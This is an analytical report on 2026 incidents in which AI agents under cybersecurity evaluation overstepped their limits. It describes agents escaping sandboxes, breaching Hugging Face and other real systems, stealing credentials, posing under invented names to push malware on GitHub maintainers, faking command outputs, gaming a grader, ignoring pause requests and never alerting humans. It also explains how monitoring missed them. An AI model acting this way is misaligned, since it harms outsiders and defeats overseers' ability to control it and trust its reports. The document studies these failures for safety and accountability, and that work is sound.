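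Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), one Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the password to its GitHub account so that other agents on the same challenge could use it. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

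In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its challenge and mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the challenge. It proposed a change to the project's code that looked like a bug fix but contained malware. It then emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and created another account to pose as an independent reviewer. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. Willison, citing AISI's technical report, shows that the agent planned to post the fake reviewer's support a few minutes later so that it wouldn't look coordinated. A maintainer rejected the change.

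AISI set out to measure how well models could hack a simulated network, not whether they would deceive strangers, and it says the severity of what happened was unexpected. It later described the episode as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". It did uncover something important, but the part of the episode on GitHub wasn't controlled. AISI also declared a security incident, which is a more accurate description of that part.

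The sandbox held in the sense that no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because the need for such an instruction hadn't been clear with earlier models. Protecting outsiders therefore depended on the agents' own restraint, which failed.

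Willison was most surprised by the lack of any network restriction, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up. That's fair about the choice of targets, since a model told to hack something and given the whole internet will probably find something to hack. The set-up explains less about the fake reviewer. AISI also found that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within its intended scope, which would push them towards unusual methods. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

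The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They could evidently stop the agents, but for up to three days they didn't know they needed to. They found out only because one agent had used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions.

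AISI found no resulting harm, but outsiders were still affected. The maintainers had to deal with a campaign of deception, and the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a suspicious user had opened its code. AISI admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented success.

### "It thought it was a simulation"

Anthropic relied heavily on this excuse in its July report. It said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably reasonably, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement in its later analysis, and now says it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

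The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the system was real only three times, for about 1% of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did while pursuing the task.

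The researchers also paused the recorded run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. After the harness summarised the model's history for the second time, the figure rose to about 40%, although the outside world hadn't changed. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that its answer would be private.

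A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead with the attack in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. If it had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

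When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It therefore seems to have been willing to attack only when it was unsure whether the host was on the public internet.

A model that goes ahead because it thinks its target is probably not real still has a dangerous disposition. At one point, Mythos 5 was asked how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Even if 5% had been honest and accurate, a model that goes ahead whenever it puts the chance at 5% will hit a real target about once in every 20 such decisions.

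Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its belief about permission therefore affected its behaviour, which makes its excuse somewhat better, but it almost never tried to check that belief.

The internal research model may have stopped on its own in July only by luck. Stopping made it look the best of the three, but when the researchers reran it from points in the recording, it usually continued the attack.

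In the UK case, AISI describes the evidence on what the agent believed as mixed. The agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. It timed the fake review carefully, which would make sense whether it thought the developers were real people or scripted characters.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test of their alignment. In a hacking exercise, however, suspecting a test can make an attack seem harmless to the model. Researchers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that suspicion always changes behaviour in the same direction.

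This also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Anthropic built a simulated copy of Mythos 5's situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

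An agent's mistaken belief can also mislead its overseers. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that the software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitoring software should check which addresses an agent contacts, whatever the agent writes about them.

The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had to deal with stolen credentials regardless of what the model believed. An investigator should consider the agent's beliefs when judging what it might do next, but not when recording whom it affected.

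### Six warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale that it applied to these incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed it in February 2026, borrowing from the way intelligence agencies warn of attacks. They track seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Their text mentions five warning levels, but the scale runs from 0 to 5, which makes six:

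| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicator observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
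| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, and harm at scale |

In August, IST placed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's incidents and the UK case at Level 2. It said incidents reach this level when they move from testing to production and when several indications converge on the same indicator, here unauthorised resource acquisition. The August rule is stricter than the February version, which joins those conditions with "or".

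The blackmail simulations stay at Level 1 under the August rule because nothing left the laboratory. Under the February wording, they and the shutdown experiments could together reach Level 2, since both point to self-preserving behaviour. The August rule is more sensible here because the experiments are still staged, even if several of them point to the same behaviour.

Anthropic's incidents fit Level 2 only if "production" refers to the systems the agents attacked. Those systems were in real use, but Anthropic was still testing the agents. IST evidently counts an attack on a live system as a move to production. That's a reasonable way to measure danger to outsiders, but it makes it harder to tell a faulty test from a faulty product.

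Level 2 looks too low for the UK case. IST itself identified three indicators in it, namely unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The scale lists two indicators in the same system under Level 3, and three in a single case under Level 4, along with the kind of concealment the agent attempted. It doesn't make clear whether a case has to meet all of a level's conditions or only one. If one is enough, the UK case belongs at Level 4, but if all are required, it falls short because such incidents weren't widespread and AISI found no harm.

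Part of the problem is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the scale to describe the overall state of the risk, like a national terrorism threat level, but IST used it to grade particular incidents. The lower levels also don't depend on whether anyone was supervising, so an attack that overseers stopped within a minute and one they discovered seven months later could both be Level 2.

### The cases side by side

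The four questions separate the cases more clearly, and they show which precaution was missing:

| Case | Did researchers set out to elicit the behaviour? | Did the boundary hold? | Did overseers know, and could they have stopped it? | Did effects reach outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail simulations, 2025 | Yes | Yes: the company, its staff and its email were fictional | Yes: they were looking for this behaviour and controlled the simulation | No |
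| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, January to July 2026 | No: they wanted attacks on fictional targets | No: the internet connection was open | They could have stopped the runs, but didn't know until afterwards, in one case about seven months later | Yes: agents entered real systems and took credentials and data |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | No: they wanted attacks on a simulated network | The sandbox held, but the agents' restraint, which protected outsiders, did not | Not for up to three days; once alerted, they stopped every run within about an hour | Yes: an agent tried to deceive software maintainers and briefly had access to a user's isolated environment |

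## A full worked example: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face also began as a cybersecurity test, but it involved far more agents than the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed early signs of it weeks before.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use one named weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. They worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a storage service inside its research network that could download packages from the internet. In disclosing the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

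### What happened, in order

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.

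On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to that run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic became so heavy that Artifactory went down late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI restarted its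 cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. By that evening the agents had new message boards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the main board to an agent that had decided its task was impossible and wanted ideas. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

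On 9 July, agents broke into a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents extracted internal credentials from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

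At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company still didn't know which model had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

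Meanwhile, agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, an alert on those systems led staff to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that had led the attack. The company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed.

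OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a publicly available version. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

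### How good the evidence is

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, so the main facts of the break-in don't depend on OpenAI's account. The evidence about the agents' reasoning is weaker. It comes largely from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues, who work for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mention. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

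They needed that access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysts' summaries made the attackers' coordination look more impressive than it was. They didn't notice the analysts lying, but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

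At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands or results that the agents had faked. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. So the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but claims about why the agents acted deserve more doubt.

### Were they tools?

The agents clearly acted even when nobody was using them, since many ran for days after receiving their instructions. They also seem to have had an aim beyond OpenAI's. Breaking into another company doesn't help an agent exploit a program through its named weakness, but it might help the agent get the grader to record a pass.

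The agents' mistake about the grader is stronger evidence. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make the flags seem honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so they could have passed on the first night, and the break-in didn't raise their scores. Agents that wanted only the flags would have stopped once they had them, but these kept going because they believed they still wouldn't pass.

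Stealing test answers seems to have been a secondary motive, although many early accounts, including OpenAI's first statement, said the agents were stealing them. The AI analysts classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

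OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July accidentally provided the same test as the wall across the robot's route. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, but the agents then found another way through and a new way to leave messages. Their wider tendency to look for such routes may still have been a habit. The research model had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and was rewarded for it.

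Impossible tasks gave the agents many opportunities to fall into this habit. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked their own tasks for the group. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash it, said it would report back, and sent no further messages. An agent with no aim except its own score would have had little reason to do this. But the agents were less unified than "swarm", their own word, suggests. They ignored one another's requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

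### The memory they built

OpenAI hadn't given these agents a shared memory, but they made one out of Artifactory. Ten hours after one agent started the main board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second went on to direct much of the later work. The goal passed from one agent to the other, although neither had persistent memory in the usual sense.

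The board also made one agent's discovery soon available to all of them. Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared there 26 minutes after an agent first got a server to disclose them. An investigator who assessed each agent's access separately would have missed that the affordances of any agent on the board included whatever the other 1,200 had found and posted.

Before July, the agents wrote to Artifactory with a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing software. They weren't permitted to use it to run a message board, but nothing stopped them from doing so. OpenAI removed the credential after the July outage, but agents found a way to create another board without logging in.

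Old files caused another problem on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent involved in the first attack would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the keys and code they left.

### What the agents knew about their limits

The break-in was unsanctioned on any reasonable reading. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness and told that other methods would fail. The sandboxes were meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in these runs, isolated from one another. OpenAI could not have authorised the attack anyway, because the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

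Many agents wrote that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, models wrote that their targets were simulated or that attacking them was part of the exercise.

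Competent pursuit of the wrong goal fits best of the four explanations for an overstep. Instructions from outsiders also played a part, if other agents count as outsiders. An agent that was planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain why it followed their instructions so readily.

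Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical." When another agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But ethical objections seldom kept agents out of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in.

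None of the agents tried to tell a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the AI analysts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that there was no user to notify or that reporting wasn't their job. OpenAI could at least remove the first excuse by giving agents a way to report problems, but there is no evidence in these transcripts that many would use it.

### Eleven days, 58 days and five and a half hours

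The dates in OpenAI's report allow a separate calculation for each delay:

| From | To | Delay | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | 23 July: staff report the research models shut down | 58 days | Passing on and acting on what people had seen |
| 27 June: alert about scanning | 19 July: staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 22 days | The decision to let the run continue |
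| 8 July, 00:06: first internet access after the rebuild | 19 July, 12:03: alert | 11 days 12 hours | Seeing |
| 11 July, 04:38: first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data | 19 July, 12:03: alert | 8 days 7 hours | Seeing |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Deciding and stopping quickly |

The 58 days are approximate, because OpenAI dates the first observation only to around 26 May. Counting to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the model, would give 64 days.

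The main failure in July was in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that scanned models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it on training runs and internal coding agents, not on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the software with this incident in mind. Even an alert a little over a day before the break-in would have come about two days after the agents got online.

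Failure to notice explains only part of the 58 days. Staff noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that somebody had taken over Artifactory. The information was spread across different people, and those who could have put it together didn't have all of it. The on-call staff on 27 June knew enough to stop the run and chose not to. They may have seen the agents' hacking as part of a test of hacking ability, which would have made it look less strange than it does now. OpenAI says that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

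Stopping the runs was slow as well. Between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over the machine running their container and created another administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Still, noticing the problem took 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and the first shutdowns.

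Nobody seems to have tried redirecting the agents, so whether that would have worked is untested. There is no sign that the agents refused an order to stop, because nobody gave the July runs one until 19 July. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its systems almost six days before OpenAI's alert.

### When the test stopped being supervised

The July evaluation stopped being a supervised experiment at 00:06 on 8 July, when an agent reached the internet and nobody in charge knew. This was more than three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents began affecting outsiders on the morning of 9 July, when they ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox.

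The earlier period is harder to classify. On 26 May, agents in a separate training run used strangers' exposed credentials to create projects on Hugging Face, so supervision of that run had already failed. But from 27 June until the outage, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in the ExploitGym run were misusing Artifactory and could have stopped them. They had some oversight of that run and used it badly. Calling the whole period from May to July a single loss of oversight would hide their decision to let the agents continue.

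OpenAI wanted the agents to hack, but only the programs it assigned them. Its network boundary failed twice, and the people who ran the test didn't know where the agents had gone until Hugging Face had already dealt with them.

### The verdict under each definition

These verdicts concern OpenAI's control of its agents from 8 to 19 July:

| Definition | Did OpenAI lose control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
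| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | OpenAI could regain control by stopping the runs, and eventually did |
| EU Code | Yes if losing one ability is enough; doubtful under its rules on systemic risk | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, but neither company reported damage across the EU market |
| RAND | Arguable | Oversight failed, but it is debatable whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic |
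| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents broke their operator's rules and went beyond their intended scope |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, temporarily, if a reliable stop has to come within a day | OpenAI couldn't confine the agents, and didn't know that it needed to stop them |
| Failure of implicit or intention-based control | Yes | The developer itself failed to predict or steer its models |
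| Safety limits | Yes, from 00:06 on 8 July | The agents went outside the limit on internet access |
| Setting and reaching goals | Yes over the test; no over its products | The test didn't measure what OpenAI wanted, but customers' data and services were unaffected |
| Apollo Research's three degrees | Probably no; it was a deviation | The companies describe nothing close to $1.4 billion of damage |

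The Safety Report's definition excludes the incident because people had a clear way to regain control throughout. OpenAI could have ended the ExploitGym runs on any of those eleven days, even though it didn't know that it should.

The verdict under the UN panel's definition depends on the one-day limit. "OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its agents, from 8 to 19 July" is a fair summary if it also states that limit and that people recovered control. Someone who asks only whether a stop order would have worked once given could answer that OpenAI never lost control. That seems too generous, since a stop that depends on another company's announcement or a lucky alert is hardly reliable.

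### A warning, a security lapse or a good story

The incident looked like a loss of control to many people from the start. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) wrote for TIME that observers considered it the first real-world case, and quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, calling it "an important wake-up call". His description is compatible with classing the incident as a deviation on Apollo's own scale.

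Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in Planned Obsolescence, where she wrote for herself and not for METR. She called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The page for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* quotes a similar line, that it might be the clearest warning shot people ever get. The investigation gives good support for calling the incident a warning, but records from July can't settle whether it will be the last, because that depends on future agents. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

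The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more cautious. It called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with people's intentions. It added that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. OpenAI similarly calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, but does not say that this was one.

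Other people saw mainly poor security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. The agents did escape through that service in May, and again in July after OpenAI had repaired it.

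SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly treats the incident as an old lesson about isolating code and protecting credentials, with only the attacker's speed and autonomy being new. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack very sophisticated. Both can be right, because an attack can use familiar techniques skillfully. The autonomy matters more here than in an ordinary security review because judging loss of control requires knowing whether a person chose the target, and in this incident no one did.

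Some sceptics suspected OpenAI of using an embarrassing incident to advertise its models. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was "PR" first and an admission of fault second. OpenAI's first statement did dwell on how capable its models were. But Hugging Face had described an attack by autonomous agents five days earlier, when it had no reason to promote OpenAI's models. The suspicion is a good reason to discount OpenAI's praise for its models, but not to doubt that the break-in happened.

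The independent report met a different kind of disbelief. Platformer quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events in a short story as "too on the nose". An earlier Platformer column, *A big week for AI denialism*, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The sceptics have a point about the storytelling, though their objections don't change what the agents did to Hugging Face's servers. Quotations about a "collective" and sacrifices for the team make the agents sound like characters, and AI analysts known to overrate them helped choose the examples. The agents also never found a general way to fool the grader during the period the investigators studied.

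Experiments can partly answer whether the restrictions or the models were to blame. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports people who blame the set-up. But the restrictions explain only how the agents got out, not why some agents carried on with the attack after writing that it was out of scope. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the exposed credentials and post them for the others.

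## Deciding who answers for the agent and what must be reported

People at OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking, let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, and restarted the tests on 7 July, though no person picked Hugging Face as a target. Many people who still call AI agents tools want investigators to concentrate on decisions like these, and their argument is worth considering even for those who think "tool" is the wrong word.

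### The case for starting with the managers

Nguyen and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

- A model's outputs result from human processes and decisions, and don't reflect any intent, knowledge or agency of the machine's own.
- OpenAI's decision-makers set the agents' goals and limits, even though nobody approved each action.
- Nothing suggests that people could not have controlled these agents.
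- Investigators should therefore treat the episode as a series of ordinary safeguard failures, and begin with what the company's managers decided.

They also think companies would like officials to treat "Who is liable?" as a new and exceptionally complex question. They worry that opening an inquiry with a model's strange behaviour helps the company, because such behaviour sounds like something nobody could have anticipated.

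The claim about goals and limits is correct and is almost enough on its own to support the conclusion. The claim about agency goes further than the argument needs. A sheepdog's behaviour also results from how people chose to breed and train it, but it can still chase the postman against its owner's wishes.

Whether people could have controlled the agents depends on whether control means stopping them or confining them. Nobody gave the July runs a stop order until 19 July, so there is no evidence that an earlier one would have failed. But OpenAI tried to confine the agents when it rebuilt Artifactory, and they were back on the internet about a day after the tests restarted. That is some evidence that OpenAI couldn't confine them with the methods it was using.

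Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position in between. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

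Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already given another reason to look beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious web page or attachment. The model writing the email can't see that page, so the only way to make it refuse is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They argue that because harm depends on context the model often lacks, work on the model alone can't make it safe, and other defences, such as email scanners, have to provide most of the protection. They suspect that people still treat safety as a property of the model because it is convenient, since a company would then be liable only when its safety guarantee failed.

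This is a good argument about misuse, which is its main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking, and the Hugging Face case shows why. The agents had the relevant context, since many of them wrote that the attack was unauthorised but continued it anyway. Their surroundings also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that the same models attacked far less often under the instructions and harness its customers use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This distinction makes little difference to whether OpenAI answers for the break-in, because OpenAI controlled both the models and the system around them.

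### From "it acted on its own" to "nobody is to blame"

People are responsible for more than what they choose. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel and hits someone didn't choose to hit them, but is still responsible for driving while exhausted. Similarly, the fact that a company's agent pursued its own course doesn't mean that no person is responsible.

A more careful company would say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This can be a real defence, because negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person would have anticipated. But evidence about the agents' behaviour can defeat this defence as easily as support it. OpenAI's staff saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, so it's hard to call the return of both in July unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues are right to fear a report that describes only the agents. A report should also give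 the dates on which people learned what the agents were doing, and say how those people responded. It should still describe the agents' conduct, because that is some of the best evidence against the company.

OpenAI's responsibility also doesn't show that its agents had no aims of their own. The law has recognized for centuries that employers can be responsible for what their employees do, and owners for what their animals do, even though employees and animals have their own aims.

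### Employees, animals and products

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential problem, found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. If some rental businesses lost bookings as a result, they might seek compensation from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider.

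An employer generally answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the act. By analogy, PocketOS answers to its customers for its agent's actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American summary of agency law, the law on people who act for others, which describes an agent as acting "subject to the principal's right of control". The principal, the person the agent acts for, only needs to have that right, so failing to use it is no excuse.

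The analogy with employment fails when an agent acts for purposes of its own. An employer usually doesn't answer for an employee who abandons the job for their own purposes, though it may still answer for careless supervision. Applied to AI, that rule would reward a company for proving that its agent had gone off on its own. Employment law is also designed for human wrongdoers, whom victims can sue and employers can dismiss. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents because incentives and penalties are of little use in managing software. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and rely on engineering to prevent them, for example by limiting what an agent can request through the interfaces that connect it to other programs.

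Animals are a better fit in one respect, since nobody expects a tiger to share its keeper's goals. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A dog's keeper was liable only after learning that this particular dog was dangerous, although many American states now make owners liable for the first bite. If the old rule about dogs were applied to OpenAI, its liability would depend on what its staff had already seen these agents do, which by July was a lot.

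But developers replace their models every few months. If each new model counts as a new dog, the one-bite rule would excuse the first harm each one causes. The rules on animals also focus on the keeper, but Anthropic has much more influence over what its model does at PocketOS than a breeder has over what a dog does in a stranger's house. Animals don't receive written instructions either, so these rules offer little help in deciding whether an agent's instructions were at fault.

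Product liability extends to the developer, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if someone else was using the product when it failed. A tendency to use any access key it finds looks like a defect in a coding agent, provided the maker could reasonably have designed it out. On this view, an unwanted aim is one kind of defect. But an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the operator's instructions and what the operator left accessible, so each company can blame another. American courts also disagree about when software counts as a product, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes it.

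Hugging Face would have a further problem with a product liability claim, because product liability generally covers products that a business supplies to others, and OpenAI had never released the research model that led the attack. Ordinary negligence fits the case better because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care towards outsiders when it ran a dangerous test.

None of these bodies of law requires the agent to be a mere tool. They differ in who pays and what the victim has to prove.

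### Making the agent a legal person

If the agent itself could be the defendant, it would be harder to determine who is responsible. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, a case that Desai and Riedl mention among their examples. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

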